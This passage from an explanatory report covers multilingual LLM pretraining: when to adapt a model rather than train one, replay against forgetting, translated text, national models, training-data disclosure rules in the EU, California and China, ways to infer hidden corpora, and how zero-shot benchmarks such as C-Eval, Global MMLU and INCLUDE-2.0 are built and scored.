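N is the number of parameters. (A caption in their paper has a constant nine times larger, which does not match the measured crossovers.) Training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so dividing C by 6N gives the crossover in tokens:

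D ≈ 186,000 × N^0.65

Doubling the model's size therefore raises the crossover by 57%. A plausible reason is that a larger starting model has already learned more, so a new model of the same size needs longer to match it. The formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Crossover, tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 0.5 trillion |
| 27 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 70 billion | 2.1 trillion |

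By this estimate, Qatar was right to adapt an existing model, since 120 billion tokens is far below the crossover for a model with 27 billion parameters. The larger Jais 2 model is close to its crossover if all 2.2 trillion tokens count, but far below it if only the Arabic ones do. But the last two rows go well beyond the sizes that Longpre and colleagues tested, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that repeated text is less useful. The result also depends on the starting model, and companies like Google train theirs on trillions of tokens, which probably keeps adapting the better choice for longer. For most languages, adapting is the only real option, because they have nowhere near 144 billion tokens of text.

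### Forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining can damage what a model already knows. If the new text is all Thai, training changes the parameters in whatever way improves the prediction of Thai. Some of those changes make English predictions worse, and with no English in the training text, nothing corrects them. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original text, or something similar, into the new corpus. If r is the share of replayed text, training lowers

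(1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

If the training data includes no English (r = 0), the model can forget English without any increase in its training loss. A higher r protects the old skills better but leaves less of the training budget for the new language.

The Jais team used 50% replay when it trained its finished base model further on selected Arabic and synthetic text. Developers who adapt another company's model usually don't have the original corpus, so they use similar public text instead. The English and code in SEA-LION's mixture probably serve this purpose, and the newest version includes mathematics, code and worked reasoning partly to preserve Nemotron's abilities.

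*Jais 2* also reports a small experiment that shows how quickly the balance can shift. The team changed the mixture for only the last tenth of training, in models with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Mixture in the last tenth | Arabic score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (28% Arabic, 40% general web) | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| 80% Arabic, 7% general web | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| 5% Arabic, 80% mathematics | 41.4 | 46.6 |

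Raising the share of Arabic to 80% improved the Arabic score by half a point and lowered the English score by half a point. Cutting it to 5% lowered the Arabic score by more than a point. These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them, but they are in the expected direction. A longer run with no replay would probably do more harm.

### Translated and synthetic text

When native text runs short, developers can translate text from English or have a model write more. For the last phase of training, the EuroLLM team machine-translated part of Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles written by a language model. The team translated the articles into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese and Russian, which already have plenty of text. It did not translate any into Maltese or Irish, probably because machine translation is weakest for languages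 with little text.

The Jais team cut synthetic text from 10% to 2% of its main mixture to make room for real Arabic text. It later used more synthetic text, including textbook material in Arabic and English, and translated example answers from English where it had too few in Arabic.

Training on translations helps a model learn to translate. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the 2% of web documents that contain more than one language. Removing these documents lowered translation scores by 56%. Of these documents, 14%, or about 0.3% of the corpus, were parallel texts, which give the same content in two languages. Restoring the parallel texts brought translation scores back to 91% of the original, while restoring documents that switch between languages helped little.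 Performance on reasoning and answering questions across languages hardly changed in any version. Parallel text therefore seems to teach a model which words correspond, with little effect on its other abilities.

The effect of translated text on fluency and local knowledge is much less certain. *EuroLLM-22B* and *Jais 2* report results for whole mixtures, without isolating the effect of the translated part. Translations often keep some of the source's word order and phrasing, so a model trained on many of them may write correct but slightly foreign Italian. They also keep the source's subject matter. An American-style lesson on household budgeting may still cover college funds and health insurance after translation, and it adds nothing about Italian pensions.

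English standards can also affect which native text a model is trained on. The EuroLLM team scored web pages in all its languages for educational value, using a classifier trained on translated English pages and their ratings. A Polish page was therefore more likely to be used in the later phases of training if it resembled English pages rated as educational.

### National models and local values

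Governments and firms give several reasons for building their own models. Abbas and colleagues mention alignment with national values, control over data, and the freedom to change culturally sensitive parts without depending on an outside company. Qatar's communications ministry sponsored the first Fanar to pursue "sovereign AI". The Jais team, which includes the companies Inception and Cerebras, argues that general models only partly handle Arabic dialects and culture. The EuroLLM team wants to serve languages that other open models neglect. The Apertus team shares this goal and also wants openness and compliance with European law.

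Adapting a model gives a country only some of this control. Fanar 2.0 is built on Gemma, and Google chose the text that Gemma first learned from. The institute chose only the last 120 billion tokens. Abbas and colleagues describe Fanar 2.0 as free of any dependence on outside AI providers, which is true only in the sense that Google can't switch off a copy of Gemma running on Qatar's own machines. Similarly, a Southeast Asian model that starts from Qwen could keep some of the attitudes in Alibaba's corpus.

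There is some evidence that regional models serve local users better. *Jais 2* reports leading results among the open models it tested on two Arabic leaderboards, and strong ones on Arabic poetry and cooking. The evidence from Qatar is harder to interpret, because Abbas and colleagues' headline comparison is between Fanar 2.0 and their own earlier model, which is a third of the size. The last column is calculated from their scores:

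| Test | Earlier model (9 billion parameters) | Fanar 2.0 (27 billion) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | 71.3 | 78.9 | 26% |
| General knowledge, Arabic | 67.4 | 74.7 | 22% |
| Arabic dialects | 83.3 | 86.8 | 21% |
| Arab culture | 79.7 | 82.7 | 15% |
| Arabic grammar | 40.0 | 46.9 | 12% |

The largest improvement is in English, and the smallest are in Arab culture and Arabic grammar, where a national model should help most. This suggests that much of the gain came from starting with a larger and better model rather than from the new Arabic text.

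None of these tests shows whether a model's answers reflect local values. A model can accurately describe how Qatari families arrange a wedding and still give an opinion of it more typical of Californians. When Fanar's answers fit local norms, the cause may be the separate filter that checks them for harm and cultural fit, rather than the corpus. It is also unclear whose values count as local. Arabic is an official language in more than 25 countries, and a state institute's idea of national values may differ from what the country's citizens would say in a survey. Researchers could measure what the Arabic text itself contributes by asking Gemma the same moral and political questions before and after the extra pretraining, with the filter off, and comparing both sets of answers with a survey of Qataris.

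## What developers disclose about their corpora and what the law requires

Google has not disclosed which texts Gemma was pretrained on, and the developers of most other leading models also keep their corpora secret. Outsiders have to rely on what a developer chooses or is legally required to publish, or look for traces of the corpus in the finished model.

### Data statements, datasheets and data cards

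In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement. It records why the compilers chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, who wrote them, and when, where and for whom. The language field requires a code such as en-US and a prose description. The field for writers covers age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class. A data statement for a collection of Lagos blogs would therefore include the language variety and the writers' backgrounds, which a count by language leaves out.

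Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the same year, are longer, with several dozen questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. Compilers have to say whether a sample is representative, for instance geographically, and whether the dataset identifies groups such as age bands, but datasheets have no separate question about language variety. In 2022 Google researchers introduced data cards, which present similar information in layers, from a short overview to technical detail.

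These formats suit collections whose compilers know their sources. In a corpus made from a web crawl, the fields for region and authorship usually stay blank because nobody recorded who wrote the pages. Lucy and colleagues had to use sites' "about" pages to fill in some of these fields for English sites. Language is easier to record because programs can identify it, but they normally record only "English" or "Arabic", without the variety. Volunteers picked most of the sources for BLOOM's ROOTS corpus by hand, which allowed them to record much more.

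Many developers don't document their models at all. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the basic description of a model.

### From a table of languages to a sentence

Meta published an unusually detailed list for Llama 2 in 2023. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, reproduce it:

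| Language | Share of Llama 2's pretraining data |
|---|---|
| English | 89.70% |
| Unknown (partly program code) | 8.38% |
| German | 0.17% |
| French | 0.16% |
| Swedish | 0.15% |
| Chinese, Spanish and Russian | 0.13% each |
| 20 other languages | 0.01 to 0.12% each |

The named languages other than English add up to only 1.9%. Swedish, with about 10 million speakers, has a larger share than Spanish or Chinese. Meta listed only languages above 0.005%, and Kargaran and colleagues note that nine common web languages fall below that threshold, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Persian. Arabic makes up about 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, so Meta's selection and filtering seem to have cut its share by a factor of more than 100. Some Arabic pages may have been counted as "unknown", the label Meta used when its language identifier's confidence was below 0.5.

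In 2024, the only figure Meta gave for the languages in Llama 3's corpus was that about 8% of the tokens were multilingual. That is about 1.2 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, which could be mostly German and French or include a good deal of Hindi. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

OpenAI's statements are about as vague. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the corpus as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and other languages. That description would fit a corpus that is 50% English or one that is 90% English. The same sentence appears in the *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* and the *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, although the three models' data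 end in August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. Either the mix of languages hardly changed in that year or the sentence is too general to show a change.

According to the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI uses AI models to write extra training text for several purposes, including for languages where suitable data is scarce. Part of what GPT-6 Astra learned in those languages therefore came from other models instead of native speakers. OpenAI does not name the languages or disclose the amount of generated text.

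Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "prose in a variety of languages" and over 10 trillion tokens of text, but doesn't give each language's share. The reports on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-4.5, two models that anyone can download, don't give language shares either.

In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) divides the downloadable models often called open into open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and the few fully open ones, whose data is public too. The American institute Ai2 released Dolma, the 3-trillion-token corpus of its first OLMo models, 85.3% of which comes from Common Crawl. Researchers can measure a public corpus themselves instead of relying on the developer's figures. Nayeem and Rafiei, for example, could count American spellings in Dolma, which outsiders cannot do for GPT-6 Astra's corpus.

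### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, scores large developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Twenty of the indicators concern data, including one on the mix of languages, which earlier editions combined with other facts about data sources.

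Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria for several indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. For the rest, the researchers searched for the information themselves and may have missed some.

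Training data was among the weakest areas in all three editions. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on the resources behind their models, which include data. This may be because business customers ask harder questions about copyright, but the comparison includes only four such companies. Companies that made their models downloadable were not always open about their data, as the scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta show.

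### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

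The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a company must report. The parts that bear on composition are:

- **Languages:** a description of the languages covered, with a focus on the EU's official ones.
- **Regions:** national, regional or demographic features of the data, if this information is readily available, relevant and practical to give.
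- **Size:** one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens of text.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Web domains:** the top 10% of the domains that the company crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Companies don't have to give the share of each language. The European Commission deliberately chose not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets, although one of its stated aims was to help businesses judge how diverse a model's data is. The size ranges are also very wide. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters all fall in the top range.

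Outsiders would learn most from the list of domains. They could use it to count government sites, newspapers and country codes, and to see, for instance, how many Arabic news sites a company used and which states own them. But the list covers only pages that the company crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from there has to name Common Crawl but not the individual domains. Similarly, a company that trains an existing model further has to describe only the text it added, and must refer readers to the original developer's summary for the rest.

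### What companies have filed

Few companies published summaries in the first months. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar layout, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or Mistral. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model built on a Mistral model, was the most informative about language. Its developers reported using Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

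Blankvoort and colleagues also designed a grading scheme with 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which now applies the scheme to new summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that it believes should have one. Some of its grades are:

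| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | B+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades measure how well a company filled in the template, and most of the checks don't concern language. The grades also favour developers with simple data. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed material, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little detail about licensed data.

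The public summaries have gaps in the fields that would reveal most about the composition of the corpora. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had listed the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which monthly crawls they used. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra gives types of site, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals", instead of names. In early August 2026, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The lab has since added DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent to its list.

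According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. If the office insists on the lists of domains, the summaries could become much more useful for studying regions and publishers, even without each language's share of the data.

California's training data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including their sources, their copyright status and whether they contain personal information. It does not require developers to disclose languages or regions. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as broad and general.

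### The Chinese rules

China regulates what goes into a corpus. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources and work to make their training data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also explain the sources, size and types of that data to regulators on request, but they don't have to disclose this information to the public.

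In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards turned these general duties into numerical tests, in a technical document called TC260-003. A developer that follows it proceeds like this:

1. Before collecting text from a source, the developer assesses its content. If more than 5% is illegal or harmful, it rejects the whole source.
2. After collecting the text, it checks again and drops the source if the share is above 5%.
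3. It filters the remaining text with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
4. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 98% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the corpus against the same standard.

If 6% of the articles on a foreign news site break the rules, the developer has to exclude the entire site, including the articles that comply. If only 4% break them, the developer may use the site but has to filter it, because the finished corpus may contain at most 2% unacceptable text.

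TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, and 29 of them count as illegal or harmful content in a corpus. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", an official set of twelve values that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law. This group has eight risks, such as inciting subversion of the state, damaging the country's image, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard restricts what developers can include in a corpus, but it doesn't require any minimum amount of text that promotes the core values.

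Developers must also have several sources for each language and each type of data, and must combine foreign and domestic sources in a reasonable proportion. Ten provincial newspapers that print the same government statement would count as diverse sources. Another clause forbids training on information that Chinese law requires to be blocked. Read strictly, this clause could exclude all of Chinese Wikipedia, including articles that break no rule, such as those on chemistry.

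The effect of these requirements on corpora is hard to measure. PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 already used lists of sensitive words in 2021, and Yuan's list had 9,759 words, close to the minimum of 10,000 that TC260-003 sets. Developers don't publish the sources they reject, so outsiders can't tell how strictly they apply the 5% limit.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept most of the requirements. It took effect in November 2025, together with a companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data. Both standards are formally voluntary, but public services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, which gives developers a strong reason to comply.

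The same rules also cover what a model writes. Under TC260-003, a developer tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions about subjects such as Chinese politics, history and religion. When a Chinese model avoids a question about Tiananmen, the cause could therefore be text missing from the corpus or later training to pass these tests.

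### Inferring a hidden corpus

A tokenizer's vocabulary is often public even when the corpus is secret, and it holds information about the text that produced it. The vocabulary file usually records the order in which byte-pair encoding merged pairs, with the most frequent first. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues used this order to estimate the mix of languages. Suppose a tokenizer's sample contains only English and Spanish, with these invented frequencies per thousand pairs:

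| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| d + e | 6 | 26 |
| t + h | 20 | 2 |
| u + e | 5 | 15 |

Let a be the share of English. If the tokenizer joined "th" before "ue", then "th" was at least as frequent in the mixture:

20a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 5a + 15(1 − a)

so a is at least 0.46. If it joined "de" before "th", then

6a + 26(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 2(1 − a)

so a is at most 0.63. Two merges therefore put English between 46% and 63%, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. With this method, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English.

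That figure describes the tokenizer's sample, which can differ a lot from the training corpus. For Llama 3, the same method gave a multilingual share of about 48% for the tokenizer's sample, while Meta put the multilingual share of the model's training tokens at 8%. Developers may balance the sample so that other languages get a fair share of the vocabulary. Similarly, the Chinese spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary show that spam was common in the tokenizer's sample, but OpenAI could have removed the spam before pretraining.

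Researchers can also test for memorised text by giving the model the first half of a distinctive passage and checking whether it continues word for word, as some have done with phrases from Chinese state media. A fairly long exact match is good evidence that the model trained on the passage, probably many times. It does not identify the source, because the model may have learned a newspaper's words from a blog that copied them. Failure to continue the passage proves very little, since models can't recite most of the text they trained on only once, and developers often train assistants not to reproduce long passages.

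Statistical tests for whether a single document was in the corpus are weaker. They typically check whether a model gives a text a higher probability than it would if the text were new. Duan and colleagues reported in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that such tests were barely better than guessing in most settings, even on models with a known corpus. Some earlier tests had succeeded partly by detecting dates, because the "new" texts were from a later period. These tests also need the model's probabilities, which companies rarely provide for their best models.

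How well a model handles a language is a rougher clue to how much text in that language it was trained on. Kargaran and colleagues compare a model's internal representations of 100 sentences with those of their English translations. Their score is the share of pairs in which each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence in the other language. The score correlated at 0.90 on average with the models' results on ordinary tests, so it is a good guide to which languages a model handles well. But it is a poor guide to the amount of training text in each language, because a small language can score well through transfer from a larger related one.

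## How models are tested without task-specific training

Most comparisons of corpora rely on test scores. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell favourable Chinese product reviews from unfavourable ones. In fine-tuned testing, the researcher trains the model further on labelled reviews, often thousands, and then tests it on new ones. In few-shot testing, the model gets no further training, but the prompt includes a few labelled reviews before the new one. In zero-shot testing, the prompt has only the new review and a question or instruction.

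Fine-tuning was the norm until about 2020. But a fine-tuned score depends on the labelled examples as well as the corpus, so it is a poor measure of what a model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning also requires a separate training run for each task, which Wu and colleagues considered uneconomic for the largest Yuan 1.0 model. After GPT-3 did well on many tasks from a prompt alone, zero-shot and few-shot tests became standard for large models. Of these methods, zero-shot testing is closest to how people use an assistant, and it needs no labelled training data, which is scarce in most languages.

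Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning can rank the same models differently. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 13 billion parameters. One processes a prompt strictly from left to right, while the other can use the whole prompt at once. On nine Chinese tasks, the left-to-right version averaged slightly higher zero-shot (56.9 against 55.8) but lower after fine-tuning (69.1 against 72.7).

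Examples in the prompt usually help base models most, probably because they show what an answer should look like. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) found that on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, five examples raised the score of a Chinese version of the base model Mixtral from 43.1% to 49.1%, but raised that of its instruction-trained counterpart only from 50.0% to 51.5%. But when Wu and colleagues had Yuan 1.0 sort app descriptions into 118 categories, three examples reduced its accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Three examples can cover at most three of the categories, and Wu and colleagues think the examples biased the model.

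### Scoring by probability or by written answer

A base model may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question, so researchers often score the possible answers instead of having the model write one. They calculate the probability that the model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice.

They usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which is the sum of the logarithms for the answer's tokens. Each of these is zero or negative, so long answers tend to get lower totals. One correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens. Another is to subtract the log-probability that the answer has after an empty prompt, because some phrases are likely whatever the question:

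adjusted score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | empty prompt)

In this invented example, the corrections change the result:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 5 |
| Log-probability after the question | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Log-probability after an empty prompt | −3.5 | −8.0 |
| Adjusted score | −0.5 | +2.0 |

A has the higher total, but B has the higher mean per token and adjusted score. Compared with an empty prompt, the question made A about 40% less likely and B about seven times more likely, so the model seems to associate B with the question. But neither correction is always right. The mean per token, for instance, favours long names with predictable endings, such as "United Arab Emirates", in which the last word is almost certain after the first two.

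Researchers can instead let the model write an answer and have a program read it. They often have to, because several companies don't provide probabilities. For this reason, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test in 91 languages, asked every model to write the letter of its answer. They acknowledge that this partly tests whether a model follows instructions, which it learns mostly in post-training. A base model that knows the answer but writes a sentence instead of a letter may get no credit. But written answers can reveal problems that probabilities hide. Penedo and colleagues note that some multilingual models score well on multiple-choice tests but reply in the wrong language when they have to write.

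### Calibration in Yuan 1.0

Wu and colleagues used the empty-prompt correction, which they call calibration, on Yuan 1.0. To classify a headline, they put it into a Chinese template meaning "News: [headline]. This news item is about [label]" and compared the probabilities of the labels. A label that is a common word, such as "sport", could be chosen too often because the model gives it a high probability whatever the headline. They therefore divided each label's probability by its probability when "N/A" replaced the headline, which is equivalent to the subtraction of logarithms described above.

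They also expanded each label into five synonyms, so that the result would depend less on how common any one word is. The two changes together had these effects on the largest Yuan model:

| Task | Categories | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2 | 54.3% | 86.9% |
| Subjects of scientific papers | 67 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| News headlines | 15 | 53.3% | 57.2% |

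Guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so a score of 54.3% suggests that the model could hardly tell praise from complaint. With the new scoring, the same model came close to the human score of 90%. A low zero-shot score can therefore come from the scoring method rather than a gap in the corpus. Wu and colleagues do not report the effects of the two changes separately, so it is unclear which helped more. More generally, a test is no longer strictly zero-shot if researchers try many templates and synonyms and keep those that score best on labelled examples.

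### Chinese tests from CLUE to C-Eval

Chinese tests have also moved away from fine-tuning. *CLUE* (2020) has nine tasks based on original Chinese text, including one on idioms and one on ambiguous pronouns. It fine-tuned nine models on up to 577,000 examples per task. The best model averaged 74.9, compared with 85.1 for humans.

A year later, *FewCLUE* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) took six of these tasks and added three. It cut the training examples to 32 for tasks with two or three possible labels, and to 8 or 16 per category for most of the others. Results from so few examples vary a lot by chance, so it supplied several alternative training sets. ZeroCLUE is the version with no training examples. Yuan's 13-billion-parameter model led its ranking in 2021 with an average of 59.0, compared with 82.5 for humans.

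In 2023 the emphasis shifted to school and professional exams, which need no fine-tuning and cover far more knowledge. The first results were poor. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, 2023) tested models on medicine, law, psychology and education, and the best zero-shot average was 51.2%. No model scored above 23.9% in law. *M3KE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) collected 20,477 questions covering primary school to college.

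C-Eval and CMMLU became the two standard tests. Both follow the format of MMLU, the broad English exam, but use Chinese material. The C-Eval (2023) website lists 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, at four levels from middle school to professional exams. CMMLU has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics.

C-Eval no longer separates the strongest models well. LLM Reference's *C-Eval* lists a top score of 92.8%, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model from January 2025. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls a test saturated once a critical mass of models exceeds 90%, because the remaining differences reveal little about which model is better. CMMLU probably has much the same problem, since its questions are similar. MMLU is saturated, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and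 Claude Opus 5 were released without an MMLU score.

C-Eval and CMMLU are still useful for base models, which score lower. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun used both with five examples in the prompt. StepFun also used Chinese SimpleQA, whose short factual questions have no answer options, so a model can't succeed by eliminating wrong ones. Another language model grades the answers. StepFun's tests of its finished assistant included programming, web search and the use of software tools.

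*Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026) relies mainly on 588 Chinese questions from MMLU-ProX, a harder test derived from MMLU and available in 29 languages. MMLU-ProX is translated from English, so using it instead of C-Eval makes the questions harder but their content less specific to China.

Some newer tests cover material that the national exams miss. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests 18 models on recently coined Chinese words. A Qwen model judges whether their definitions are correct. This could help the four Qwen models among the 18, because language models tend to favour their own writing, although the judge has a reference definition for comparison. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) and *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) add tests for Hong Kong and for China's minority languages.

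### What translation does to a test

Most languages have nothing like C-Eval, so developers often translate MMLU. Some translations are wrong, and many are correct but unnatural. Translation can also make the right answer easier or harder to choose. If a French question ends in "la", a model can rule out every masculine option. If the right answer is masculine and the translator used "la" by mistake, the grammar makes that answer less probable, and a model may get the question wrong even if it knows the fact.

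For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) translated MMLU into 41 languages with Google Translate. To reduce translation errors, they had people correct samples in 15 of those languages and used existing human translations for another ten. The reviewers changed 36.9% of the questions they checked. Professionals changed 38.5% and volunteers 17.7%, probably because of how much time they had rather than the quality of the translations. Machine translation has improved since 2024, so a new translation would need fewer corrections.

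Even a perfect translation of MMLU would keep its subject matter. Singh and colleagues had 200 people review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, with at least three people checking each question. Of these questions, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of the Western culture questions concerned the United States.

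Every question checked in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject was culturally dependent, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. So in the Yoruba version, a model gets points for predicting American moral judgments and could lose points for giving the judgment most Nigerians would give. A developer who chooses a corpus by how well models trained on it score on translated MMLU is, to a small extent, selecting for knowledge of American values.

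To check how culturally dependent questions affect rankings, Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on the culturally dependent questions alone, and on the remaining questions. Compared with the full-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally dependent questions, by a total of 7.3 places. On the remaining questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 places.

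This difference is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it seems. Questions that don't depend on culture make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking of models on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. The subjects also differ, with humanities making up 56% of the culturally dependent questions and 10% of the others, and science and mathematics making up 3% and 45%. Some models may have moved up because they are better at history than at physics. The selection of questions affects average scores so much that models scored higher on the culturally dependent questions than on the others in the full test, but lower in a smaller version with equal numbers of both.

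### Tests written in their own language

The alternative is to collect questions originally written in the language. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) contains 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages and 52 countries, including university entrance exams, professional certificates and driving tests. Only about a third of the questions, such as those on mathematics, have answers that don't depend on the region. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, correctly answered about 77% of a sample of 22,635 questions.

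INCLUDE-2.0, published in November 2026, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. It treats language and country separately, since a correct answer about Mexican law may be wrong in Spain. Every question also has an English translation, so researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in two languages. The table shows some of Romanou and colleagues' results, in per cent, where guessing would give 25%.

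| Model | All questions, original | All questions, English | Region-independent, original | Region-independent, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 67.3 | 64.7 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | 38.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 50.6 |

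Translating questions into English also seems to lower scores. The commercial models tested, which already have newer versions, do better in the original language even on region-independent questions, such as those in mathematics and physics, where English should be at least as easy for them. GPT-5.5 made the translations, and people did not check them all, so errors probably explain part of the loss. The models may also have seen some of the original exams in their training corpora.

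Apertus has the opposite pattern. Although its corpus covers 1,811 languages, it scores higher in English than in the original languages, where its results are not far above guessing. The requirement to answer with a single letter may have lowered its scores, since it did much better on the translated exam in the EuroLLM team's comparison. But that comparison covered only EU languages, most of which have far more text than the languages added in INCLUDE-2.0.

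Overall rankings also hide differences between languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the best average, but another model scores higher in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference is statistically significant in only eight of those. Someone choosing a model for Ewe or Maithili should look at the results for that language.

Native tests, unlike translated ones, use different questions in each language, which makes scores harder to compare. If a model gets 60% in Hindi and 70% in Finnish, it may know less in Hindi, or the Indian exams may be harder. Asking the same questions in English, as Romanou and colleagues did, helps separate these explanations, but only if the translations are good. Exams also cover what schools and licensing authorities consider important, so a model could pass them all and still know little about, for example, how people in the region behave at a funeral.

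### Prompt wording and prompt language

The wording around a question can affect a score as much as the question itself. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some models' MMLU scores changed a lot when the instructions were paraphrased, and changed further when the answer labels were shuffled. The paper therefore gives the median score over five versions of the instructions. The models it tested are long out of date, but few test results since then include the range of scores across different instructions.

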